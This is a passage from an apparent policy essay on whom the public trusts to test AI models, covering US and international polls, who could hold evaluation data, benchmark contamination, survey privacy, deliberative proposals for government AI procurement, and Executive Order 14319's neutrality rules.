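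The poll ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*, so it predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the pledges of deeper access that followed.

More recent polls also find strong support for outside checks. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. It found that 89% supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. But the reported answers to the question about publishing results don't include "not sure". When another question let people say they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 56% did. The 89% probably includes many people who had never thought about the subject.

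That other question was "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" The model was Anthropic's, and the company was then in a dispute with the US government over the model's safety. Thirty percent of respondents chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) summarises this as Americans trusting the government twice as much, which is true only of the 44% who chose either one. Independent experts, the most popular choice in Gallup's poll, were not an option.

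In a May 2026 poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17% wanted companies to test voluntarily and 12% wanted release without prior testing (The Hill, *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing*, 2026). The group has an interest in this result, but the Republican figure is still notable because President Trump opposes slowing AI development.

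Support for AI safety standards doesn't show whom people trust to do the testing. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% of Americans supported requiring companies to meet "independent safety standards", even if this slowed development. A company could still test itself against such standards. People might be less happy with that arrangement, since 74% in the same poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

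#### What people mean by "independent experts"

Anthropic has also asked the general public about trust in a survey called the Anthropic Public Record, which it plans to repeat regularly. The survey ran in November and December 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic Survey Reveals Public's AI Hopes and Fears*). Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, compared with 43% for independent experts. Anthropic chose the questions and could have withheld this result, so its publication is slight evidence against the idea that companies release only flattering findings.

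The 43% is well below the 72% in Gallup's poll. The surveys had different questions and respondents, so the gap may mean little. But people may also be happier with experts checking a model than making decisions about it, much as they want an accountant to audit a charity but not choose its causes.

Pollsters rarely say who the experts are, who chose them or who pays them. A respondent may imagine a university professor with full access to the company's records, but the evaluator may sell products to AI developers and see only what the company agreed to show. Trust in scientists also varies by party. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 US adults, conducted from 7 to 16 October 2025, Democrats and Republicans differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind, although they did not divide sharply over AI itself.

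### What 1,000 Americans put first in 2023

CIP, the non-profit that runs Global Dialogues, asked people to rank concerns instead of choosing a tester. In June 2023, it gave 1,000 Americans, matched to the census on age, gender, income and region, an unfinished sentence about AI safety that ended "I want to make sure…". On the website AllOurIdeas, they saw two endings at a time, chose the one that mattered more, and could add their own. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 endings in the final pool, including all of the top five, and CIP wrote the rest (CIP, 2023).

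CIP designed its endings to help decide which tests of AI to build. Some concerned who should measure and reduce risks, how often, and whether the public should see the results. CIP doesn't report on those topics separately in its main findings. They fall mostly within a broad governance category of 32 endings, which ranked third of 15 categories. Oversight, which included monitoring by both outsiders and companies, came first. An ending about checking models for harm after release as well as before ranked 33rd of 136.

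The rankings show what people considered more urgent, not what they supported. Nearly everyone might want the public to see test results, but that ending would still score poorly if voters usually saw it beside one about preventing violence. We therefore can't tell from the rankings how many Americans wanted outside testers.

CIP's results suggest that participants wanted rules for AI and put neither extreme first. That is a fairer reading than CIP's conclusion that people categorically reject a "Wild West" for AI. The lowest-scoring ending called for getting rid of regulations, but the third-lowest said AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons. CIP's moderators also removed statements that nobody could act on, such as one saying humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all.

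In its response, OpenAI accepted that people's overreliance on AI, the top concern, needed more thorough evaluation, and pointed to projects already under way. CIP had also recommended that companies share data on real use with outside researchers, but OpenAI didn't commit to that.

### Regulating AI

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of US adults surveyed said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats. The survey covered 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July and had a margin of error of 3.5 points.

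Two polls in September found public doubts about letting AI companies manage safety on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. People tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own, and wanted companies and the government to share the job. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to have a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

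However, Americans have little confidence in the government that would regulate AI. AP reports that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about four in ten trusted neither major party on AI. The poll came out in early October, when Fortune covered it in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

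Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* collects international surveys, including two on trust in governments to regulate AI. The table lists them alongside the American questions about who should be in charge.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety? (Verasight) | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
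| Should the federal government or the states lead on regulating AI? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 1,330 US adults, February–March 2026 | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| Do you trust your government to regulate AI responsibly? (Ipsos) | 23,216 adults in 30 countries, March–April 2025 | 54% overall, from 31% in the US to 81% in Singapore |
| Do you trust your government to regulate AI effectively? (Pew Research Center, US answers only) | US part of a 25-country survey, spring 2025 | Trust 44%, distrust 47% |

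Ipsos and Pew asked Americans almost the same question in the same season, but the share expressing trust differed by 13 points. The wording may explain part of the gap, because a person can think a government is able to regulate AI without thinking it will do so responsibly. Comparing trust in governments with trust in companies requires a single survey that asks about both in the same words.

An independent regulator is one option for people who want rules but distrust politicians. Social Europe (2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, in which majorities in every country favoured an independent authority to "monitor and regulate" generative AI. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK. The article gives two dates for the fieldwork, spring 2024 and between 2024 and 2025. The question also combined monitoring with regulating,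 so respondents could not support an independent laboratory without also supporting a new regulator.

#### Whether events have changed people's minds

Most of the September 2026 polls can't show whether trust fell after that summer's alarming news about AI, because their questions differed from those in earlier polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated a question and interviewed many of the same people both times. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% in February and March to 68% in June and July, a change within the margin of error. Almost all of those interviews took place before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack.

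Reuters/Ipsos also repeats its questions. The share of Americans who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September margin of error as three points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is roughly four points, so this rise could also be due to chance.

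### Judging whether AI reflects people's values

In these surveys, the question closest to values comes from Ipsos, which asked whether people trust AI not to discriminate or show bias against any group. That question is about the product, not who should check it. In CIP's 2023 exercise, the category covering how AI treats people of different religions, cultures and political views ranked eighth of 15.

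We can't use polls about safety to learn whom the public trusts to measure whether AI matches what people think. If 72% want independent experts to test whether a model will help someone break into a bank, that is because experts know about break-ins. Nobody has similar expertise in whether a model's answer about abortion matches what people think. The public has to supply that standard, and the experts only have to choose the questions, find a fair sample and do the arithmetic. Some people might prefer that a polling company or a panel of ordinary citizens do this, but pollsters haven't given them those choices.

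Trust in the government is also likely to be less stable here than on safety, where both parties can more easily accept results such as those from a hacking test. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Democrats and independents trusted the federal government on AI much less than Republicans did, and suggests this was likely because Republicans controlled Washington. If so, many Democrats would reject a federal finding today that a chatbot was politically neutral, and many Republicans might reject the same finding after the next change of power.

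A pollster could fill the gap cheaply by splitting a sample in two. The pollster would ask one half who should test whether an AI model is dangerous, and the other half who should test whether its answers reflect the views of people in their country. Both questions would offer the developer, a government agency, university researchers, a citizens' panel and "not sure" as answers. Comparing the two sets of responses would show whether people think of these as separate jobs.

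### Trusting the chatbot but not the company

Agnew reports that 56.6% of participants in CIP's Global Dialogues trusted AI chatbots, while 34.6% trusted AI companies. Chatbots were distrusted by 15.5% and the companies by 36.9%. At least 22% of participants must therefore have trusted chatbots without trusting AI companies. The gap in trust is much wider than the margin of error for a Global Dialogues round, but the online panel includes many regular users of AI and may overstate trust in chatbots.

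Trust in a chatbot and trust in the company that makes it are probably about different things. People who use a chatbot every day find out whether its recipes work and its emails read well, and they may trust it for that reason. Trusting the company means believing what it says about things customers can't see. A driver can likewise trust a car to start and still doubt the manufacturer's figures for exhaust fumes.

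Like exhaust figures, a model's agreement with the public is hard for individuals to check. Each user sees only their own conversations, and a slight tilt in how a model discusses immigration shows up only when its answers to many questions are compared with many people's answers. When a developer reports that its model agrees with the public, most people can't check the claim against their own experience. Only about a third trust such companies to begin with, so an honest and careful report would meet the same doubts as a misleading one.

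High trust in chatbots could also make people less interested in anyone's tests. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) draws on an online survey of 5,154 US adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August. One of its researchers says that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. Gallup (2026) found in June that 68% of 3,152 US adults considered themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. That month, more than half of Verasight's respondents could not say whom to trust about one model.

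Someone who doubts OpenAI's published tests might ask ChatGPT whether it is politically biased and believe the reply. But OpenAI trained ChatGPT, so that person would still be relying on OpenAI.

### Whether outside testing would raise trust

People who support independent testing might still not believe the results. The poll questions above can't show whether they would, because none of them presented a test result and varied who had produced it.

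A simple experiment could test whether people's trust in a result depends on who ran the test. Researchers could tell 2,000 people that a chatbot's answers matched those of most Americans on four questions out of five, and randomly vary who they say ran the test: the developer, a firm paid by the developer, a university, a government agency, or no named tester. With 400 people in each group, the experiment could detect differences in trust of about seven points or more. A second version could add that the developer had limited what the tester saw.

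Rose points to evidence that public participation, at least, builds trust. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, credits new ways of involving citizens with helping to raise trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan also elected a different government in 2016, and its handling of the pandemic was widely admired in 2020. The reforms may have helped, but these two figures can't show how much.

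Whether people should trust a model more after it passes an outside test depends on how good the tester is. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a serious fault. A careful tester finds 18 of the 20 and clears all the sound models, so 82 models pass and 2 of them, about 2%, are faulty. A weak tester finds 4 of the 20, so 96 models pass and 16 of them, about 17%, are faulty. The chance of a fault was 20% before any test, so a pass from the weak tester should hardly change anyone's opinion. The pollution audits in Gujarat were worse than the weak tester, because auditors falsely reported that many plants met the legal limit.

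If people in the experiment trusted the paid and restricted tester as much as the independent one with full access, then the word "independent" would be leading them to trust the testing more than they should. Testers could help by publishing how often they catch faults. A developer could give them several models, some with a planted fault, and the testers could report how many they found. This also works for opinion surveys. An engineer could train a model to lean towards one party's views on housing, and the testers would have to identify the subject and which way the model leaned.

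## Who could hold the data: companies, non-profits, consortia and public bodies

Testers who plant faults in models to measure how well they find them produce questions, model answers and a record of what they missed, all of which other people will want to see. A test of agreement with public views also produces people's answers. Someone has to keep this material after the testers lose interest or funding.

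Five kinds of body could do the job. The table shows the usual arrangement for each.

| Holder | Who writes the questions | Who sees raw answers | Who pays | Who can block publication | Who could capture it | Working example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own staff | Its staff, and outsiders if it releases them | The company | The company | Its sales and product teams | OpenAI's collective alignment survey |
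| Non-profit | Its staff, sometimes with partners | Its staff and its survey platform, then anyone if it releases them | Donors and clients | Its managers and board | Large donors, or companies whose cooperation it needs | CIP's Global Dialogues |
| University or data archive | Academics | The research team, then the public or approved researchers | Mostly public grants | The team, or whoever owns the data | Funders, or the outlook of one academic field | The European Social Survey |
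| Industry consortium | Working groups of members and invited outsiders | The consortium's staff and contractors | Mostly member companies | The members, through its board | Its largest members | MLCommons' AILuminate |
| Government body | Officials or appointed committees | Officials and contractors | Taxpayers | Ministers or agency heads | The party in power, or lobbyists | The UK's AI Security Institute |

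MLCommons and the AI Security Institute test models for safety risks, not for agreement with public views. According to Frazier and Reddie, the US federal government doesn't measure how a model's reasoning compares with the public's.

A developer can block a study's publication, and it can also influence a study by choosing which subjects to ask the public about. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a blog post about OpenAI's call for democratic experiments, argues that the company wanted the public to discuss questions that AI labs find a nuisance and left out questions closer to its profits, such as who decides when to release a new version and who gets the money. OpenAI could also ignore the results.

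A non-profit has no AI model to sell, but it needs donors every year to keep a long-running survey going. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) planned to make its Global Dialogues survey permanent in 2026, with panels that question the same people repeatedly and an annual index of public trust in AI. CIP says governments in Asia, Europe and Africa have used the findings in advisory reports and in planning what to buy. If CIP closed, the survey would stop, though copies of the published data would survive. CIP keeps the data on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. CIP's profile on Mozilla Data Collective, a Mozilla Foundation platform for sharing data, lists no datasets. Depositing a second copy on that platform or in a university archive would be an inexpensive precaution.

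Universities and data archives have the most experience of looking after survey answers. The UK Data Service, for example, lets people download many anonymised surveys and lets approved researchers use more detailed records under supervision. Academics need to publish, so they have less reason than a company to hide a result. But tracking a model's drift requires asking the same questions every year, and academics get little credit for that. They may also rely on companies. According to Rose, who used to work at Meta, the Industry-Wide Forum grew out of Meta's partnership with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

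A consortium spreads the cost and gives rival companies a test that none of them controls alone. Members of the MLCommons safety group wrote in a 2024 IEEE Spectrum article that their meetings are open to anyone working in the field and that they aim for consensus. Their reports give each model a single grade, with the details underneath. Consensus should work well on questions such as whether a chatbot may help someone make a bomb, because no member wants its product to do that. It would work badly on abortion or immigration, because members could most easily agree to drop the contested questions, which are often the ones on which models differ.

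Several bodies could share the work, with a university writing the questions, a polling company collecting people's answers, and an archive keeping them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a shared database of about 230,000 AI evaluation results in one format. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere lead the project. Each record gets a permanent identifier, and nobody can delete or quietly overwrite it. If two teams report different scores for the same model, both stay visible.

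Such a database can't supply information that testers never recorded. The team found that model providers named the platform running their model only 2% of the time and gave the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, less than 25% of the time. The database also only partly supports results based on human preferences. Still, keeping old results usable saves money, since the team estimates that reproducing the database's existing results could cost up to $370,000.

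### Training to a published test

Whoever holds the data has to decide how much to publish, because developers can train on published questions and outsiders can't check secret ones.

Developers can train a model on a test by accident, because they collect huge amounts of text from the internet and a published benchmark may be in it. IBM Research compares AI tests to unsupervised exams that use the same questions every year. A model that has seen the questions can do well on them and badly on anything else, which researchers call overfitting.

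Opinion surveys are especially easy to train on because they include both the questions and the answers. GlobalOpinionQA gives the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. A developer could train a model to reproduce those percentages without changing how it talks to users about the same subjects.

Suppose a model agrees with the public on 60% of questions, and its developer then trains it on 500 published questions until it agrees on 95% of them. If the model has only memorised the answers, it will still score about 60% on 500 secret questions, and the 35-point gap will show the memorisation. If it has learned something general about what people think, its score on the secret questions will rise too. The data holder should write all 1,000 questions together and choose at random which half to publish, because otherwise there might be a gap only because the secret questions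 are harder.

#### Hidden test sets

Keeping some or all of the questions secret is the most direct protection, but secrecy is hard to maintain. A tester who sends questions to a model on the developer's servers reveals them to the developer, unless they use the kind of private testing that MLCommons describes. Secret questions may therefore stay secret for only one round of testing.

Outsiders also have to trust the holder not to change the questions after seeing the results. To show that it hasn't, the holder can publish a digital fingerprint of the question file before the test. This is a short code that a computer calculates from the file, and changing a single letter in the file produces a different code. When the holder later releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the code and check whether it matches. A match proves that the questions are the original ones, but not that they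 were good.

Companies dislike secret tests for a different reason. In June 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published draft contract terms for language models. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), a letter from a trade association for smaller technology companies, objects that the draft let the government withhold its evaluation data and methods until it was already ending a contract based on them. A company could work hard to comply and still lose the contract because an official read the rules differently.

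ACT accepts that publishing the exact tests would let companies build models just to pass them. As a compromise, it proposes that the government describe its tests in general terms when it signs the contract and not change the description afterwards. The association's members would benefit, but so would everyone else. Whoever runs a public opinion test could publish its topics, the population sampled, the number of questions and the scoring formula, and keep only the wording of the questions secret.

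#### Rotation and delayed release

The holder can also replace some questions in each round, but every new question needs new human answers. Collecting 1,000 answers to each of 100 new questions means collecting 100,000 answers. If each participant answers 50 questions for $8, that takes 2,000 people and costs $16,000, not including the cost of writing and translating the questions.

Rotation also makes it harder to follow a model over time, because a lower score may come from the new questions. Keeping 50 secret questions in both rounds would help show whether the model had changed. But the developer may have seen those 50 in the first round, so they become less reliable each time the holder reuses them.

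Delayed release means publishing the questions, people's answers and the models' answers once the test is over. Outsiders can then check everything, but only after the results have been used to make decisions. If a critic finds a slanted question a year after an agency has chosen its chatbot, the agency is unlikely to choose again. The holder could reduce this risk by letting a few outside reviewers, including known critics, read the secret questions before the test. It should also save each model's full answers, because the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time the questions are published.

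### Privacy of participants

Publishing people's answers can reveal who gave them. A Global Dialogues round has about 15 people per country on average. Suppose a dataset lists each person's country, age group, sex and religion next to their answers. Someone in Kenya who knows that a colleague took part, and that she is a Hindu woman in her fifties, could probably find her row and read what she thinks about abortion, homosexuality or the government. In some countries, people could lose their jobs or be jailed for answers like these.

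A long series of answers can identify someone even after personal details are removed. Suppose 10,000 people play a game of moral dilemmas that each split the players evenly, and one player posts five of her choices online. About 312 players will have made the same five choices. If she posts 14, probably nobody else will match her, and anyone with the full dataset can look up the rest of her answers. Real answers tend to be correlated, so identifying someone would take more than 14, but a keen player may answer dozens. CIP's plan to question the same people repeatedly has the same drawback, because each round adds to the answers linked to each person.

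Publishing only totals is safer, but totals can still reveal individual answers. If one table shows that 6 of 15 Kenyans would break a law they thought unjust, and another shows that 5 of the 14 Kenyans under 60 would, readers can work out that the one Kenyan aged 60 or over would too. Statistical offices avoid this by withholding figures for small groups.

Participants can also protect themselves by adding chance to their answers. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. If the true share of people who would say yes is *p*, the share who say yes is:

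observed share = 0.5 × p + 0.25

If 45% say yes, *p* must be 40%. Nobody can tell whether a particular person's yes was their real answer or came from the coin. But the margin of error doubles, from about three points to about six with 1,000 people, and the figure for 15 Kenyans becomes useless.

Delaying the release of records also protects people. The US Census Bureau publishes statistics soon after each census, but the National Archives keeps the individual records closed for 72 years. AI researchers can't wait that long, so detailed answers on moral and political questions probably belong in an archive that vets its users. Everyone else would get the questions, the totals and the scoring code. They could then recalculate the scores, but only approved researchers could check how the organisers cleaned and weighted the answers.

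#### Why conversations are harder to release

Survey respondents know that researchers will study their answers, and the organisers can leave out a question that might endanger someone. Chatbot conversations can include a user's symptoms, an employer's contract or the name of a sister who never agreed to share anything. Deleting names does little to protect a user who has written that she is the only children's nurse on her island.

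Automatic filters help remove identifying details, but in a large dataset even a low error rate can expose many people. Anthropic's study of Claude's values began with 700,000 conversations. If a filter had missed identifying details in one of every thousand, publishing them all would have exposed 700 people.

A set of conversations can also reveal something that no single one does. Somebody who asks about bus times, prenatal vitamins and a clinic's opening hours is probably pregnant. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed that US government contracts address this danger by protecting information that shows how the government operates, even if no single record shows it (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The final GSA contract clause contains a similar test, but it protects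 the government's secrets, not those of ordinary users.

The clause also affects what researchers could learn about AI in government. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the government owns its data and that contractors must delete it when a contract ends unless an official tells them otherwise. An agency that wanted outsiders to study how a chatbot had advised its staff would have to ask for the records before the contract ended.

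### Public reasoning fidelity

Public reasoning fidelity, Frazier and Reddie's proposal for choosing government AI, would have a government body hold the data. Congress would set up a Commission on Public AI Use inside the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI. The commission would have a committee for each field. The one for courts might include former judges, practising lawyers, court administrators, technologists and members of the public.

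Each committee would write secret scenarios and assemble the facts and arguments for each one. A panel drawn by lot would study this material, decide what should happen and give its reasons. The models would get the same material, and the committee would check whether each model's answer reached a similar outcome and reflected the same concerns and priorities as the panel's. Police forces would use scores from police scenarios, and the armed forces those from military ones.

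The reasons count because officials have to explain their decisions, and an explanation can affect later cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* supports scoring them, since it found that models could match people's verdicts while distributing their reasons differently. But Frazier and Reddie give no formula for combining outcomes and reasons, and the choice of formula can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A matches the panel on all the outcomes and 40% of the reasons, and model B matches it on 80% of each. B wins by 80% to 70% if both parts count equally, but A wins by 88% to 80% if outcomes count for four-fifths of the score.

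Small panels also make some outcomes unreliable. Suppose 54% of the public would let a tenant stay and 46% would evict her. Almost one in five panels of 100 people would have a majority for eviction by chance. The commission could avoid penalising models for this by scoring outcomes only when the panel clearly favours one side.

Frazier and Reddie are open about the weaknesses of their proposal and offer a remedy for most of them.

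| Weakness | Their remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Models score well by copying the public's mistakes | Officials may choose a model that differs, if the law or expert knowledge justifies it | An advantage in government purchasing still rewards copying |
| Developers will train to the test | Committees keep scenarios secret until the test | Developers can train on similar scenarios from earlier rounds |
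| Officials may all start to reason alike | The process should protect a range of views | They don't say how |
| The public is sharply divided on some subjects | Score how fairly a model presents each side | Someone has to decide which sides count |
| Ordinary people know little about bank capital or ozone limits | Experts prepare the material and the panel makes the judgement | The experts' framing may decide the result |
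| Politicians may take over the process | Draw panels by lot, and protect the commission's members | Appointed members still oversee the scenarios |

Frazier and Reddie argue that panels resist political takeover because "no one can pack a lottery". That is true of the draw, but people can refuse to take part. If 2% of the people invited accept, organisers can balance the volunteers by age, sex and region, but not by whatever made them willing to take part. Somebody also has to define the population from which the panel is drawn. For immigration cases, they want the panel to resemble the communities that appear before immigration courts. A critic of immigration might prefer a panel of voters, and the two panels could favour different models.

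They would protect the commission by modelling it on the US Sentencing Commission, which sets policy on federal criminal sentences. No party can hold more than a bare majority of its seats, members serve staggered six-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. But the Sentencing Commission belongs to the judicial branch, while a commission inside CAISI would depend for its staff and budget on the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire at will. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two federal employment boards while they challenged their dismissals, although the law protected them from removal without cause. Putting the commission outside the executive branch would protect it better but move it further from CAISI's technical staff.

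### A citizens' council for model constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposed letting citizens choose the rules for AI that the federal government buys. A council of 100 people, drawn by lot and representative of the country, would train for three months on how AI works and then serve for two years. It would choose three sets of rules, called constitutions, and a company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them.

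The council would choose from existing drafts instead of writing its own. AI companies, non-profits and universities could submit drafts, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The three choices would last two years, unless CAISI thought AI had changed enough to need an early review. Companies could refuse and do without the contracts, though Frazier expects few would. He also expects large firms and other buyers to prefer models that meet the same standard.

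Unlike public reasoning fidelity, this proposal concerns only the rules, so someone would still have to measure whether the models agreed with the public.

Frazier designed the council in response to two experiments at Meta. The company once let Facebook users vote on some of its policies, but the idea failed because too few people voted. It later created the Oversight Board, a group of lawyers, former politicians and other experts that reviews content decisions. Frazier thinks the board has no direct connection to users and can't handle the number of appeals. Choosing the council's members by lot avoids both low turnout and an elite board.

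Assemblies drawn by lot have a mixed record. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that President Macron's assemblies in France appear to have failed, and that this approach treats people as disinterested individuals who exchange arguments. Frazier and Reddie point instead to Ireland, where voters approved same-sex marriage and legal abortion after assemblies had recommended them, and to British Columbia, where the assembly's proposed voting system won 57.7% in a 2005 referendum that required 60%. The council Frazier proposes would have more power than most assemblies because its choices would become a condition of federal contracts.

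He calls the proposal a sketch and says there may be fatal flaws in the details. The signature rule needs work because a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect 100,000 signatures in a day with a pop-up message, which a tenants' group couldn't do. CAISI's role also needs work. It would help prepare the training materials, screen the drafts, test the resulting models and recommend reviews, though it would not choose constitutions. A government that wanted a particular result would have four opportunities to influence it.

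### Capture by governments: Executive Order 14319

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy truthful and ideologically neutral language models. Trump's case for the order begins with the fair complaint that an AI model asked for pictures of historical figures had changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders, which most people would call inaccurate.

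The order's definition of neutrality is less even-handed. Models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), the only example it gives. The order defines DEI to include discrimination by race or sex, but also the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and researchers test claims about both concepts with evidence. If an official asked a model why banks reject mortgage applications from one racial group more often, a truthful answer might discuss studies of discrimination as well as differences in income. A company worried about its contract might train the model to leave out those studies.

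The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells agencies how to apply the order, later softened this language by dropping the words "such as DEI" from its statement of the neutrality principle. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report problems. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests of how a model answers pairs of political questions. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

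The GSA's contract terms changed in the same direction. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), the March draft repeated the order's wording about DEI. The June draft banned companies from deliberately building ideological judgements into a model, including through their choice of training data. ACT pointed out that developers can't avoid choosing training data, so nearly every model would break the rule. After receiving more than 75 comments, the GSA removed most of this language. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to put accuracy and objectivity first.

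The final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, still gives the government a lot of discretion. It may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend them at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject companies whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political misuse than the earlier drafts.

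The Pentagon has kept more of the original language. Its contract templates, issued the day after the GSA clause took effect, apply the order's two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Military departments can adapt the wording but must comply with the principles. A contractor notified in writing of an answer that seems to break the rules has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

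Uneven enforcement may be a bigger danger than the order's wording, because officials who ignore one company's faults can also look harder for another's. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, describes a complaint to OMB from a coalition that included her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The complaint argued that xAI's Grok broke the order by repeating claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust deniers' talking points. By March 2026 the government had not acted against Grok and was expanding its use.

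ACT raises the same fear about Anthropic and has filed a brief supporting the company in its legal dispute with the Pentagon. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to reconsider its challenge to the Pentagon's labeling of the company as a supply-chain risk. Neither Harper nor OMB connects the templates to that case. Still, any AI company that sells to the government now knows that relations with the Pentagon can break down badly.

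The order does not show that every government would misuse a public opinion test. It covers only the government's own purchases, and public comments persuaded the GSA to remove much of the language critics feared. But a later president could keep the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" and apply it to opposition to abortion instead of to DEI.

The government has also done a poor job of protecting public records on AI. Hickok says that in 2024 federal agencies published more detailed lists of how they used AI, and that the new Trump administration swiftly removed them from AI.gov. Vendors supply documents to agencies under OMB's rules, which give the public no right to see them. Users' reports of biased answers usually go to the vendor.

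A government-run public opinion test would therefore need protections that are hard to undo. The agency that buys AI should not also write the questions or decide what counts as neutral. OMB's guidance doesn't apply to agencies that develop tests for general use, so CAISI could measure agreement with the public without adopting the order's definition of neutrality. The law that created the test could also require CAISI to send each round's questions and anonymised answers to a university archive as soon as the round ended, so that they would remain available if a new administration cancelled later rounds.
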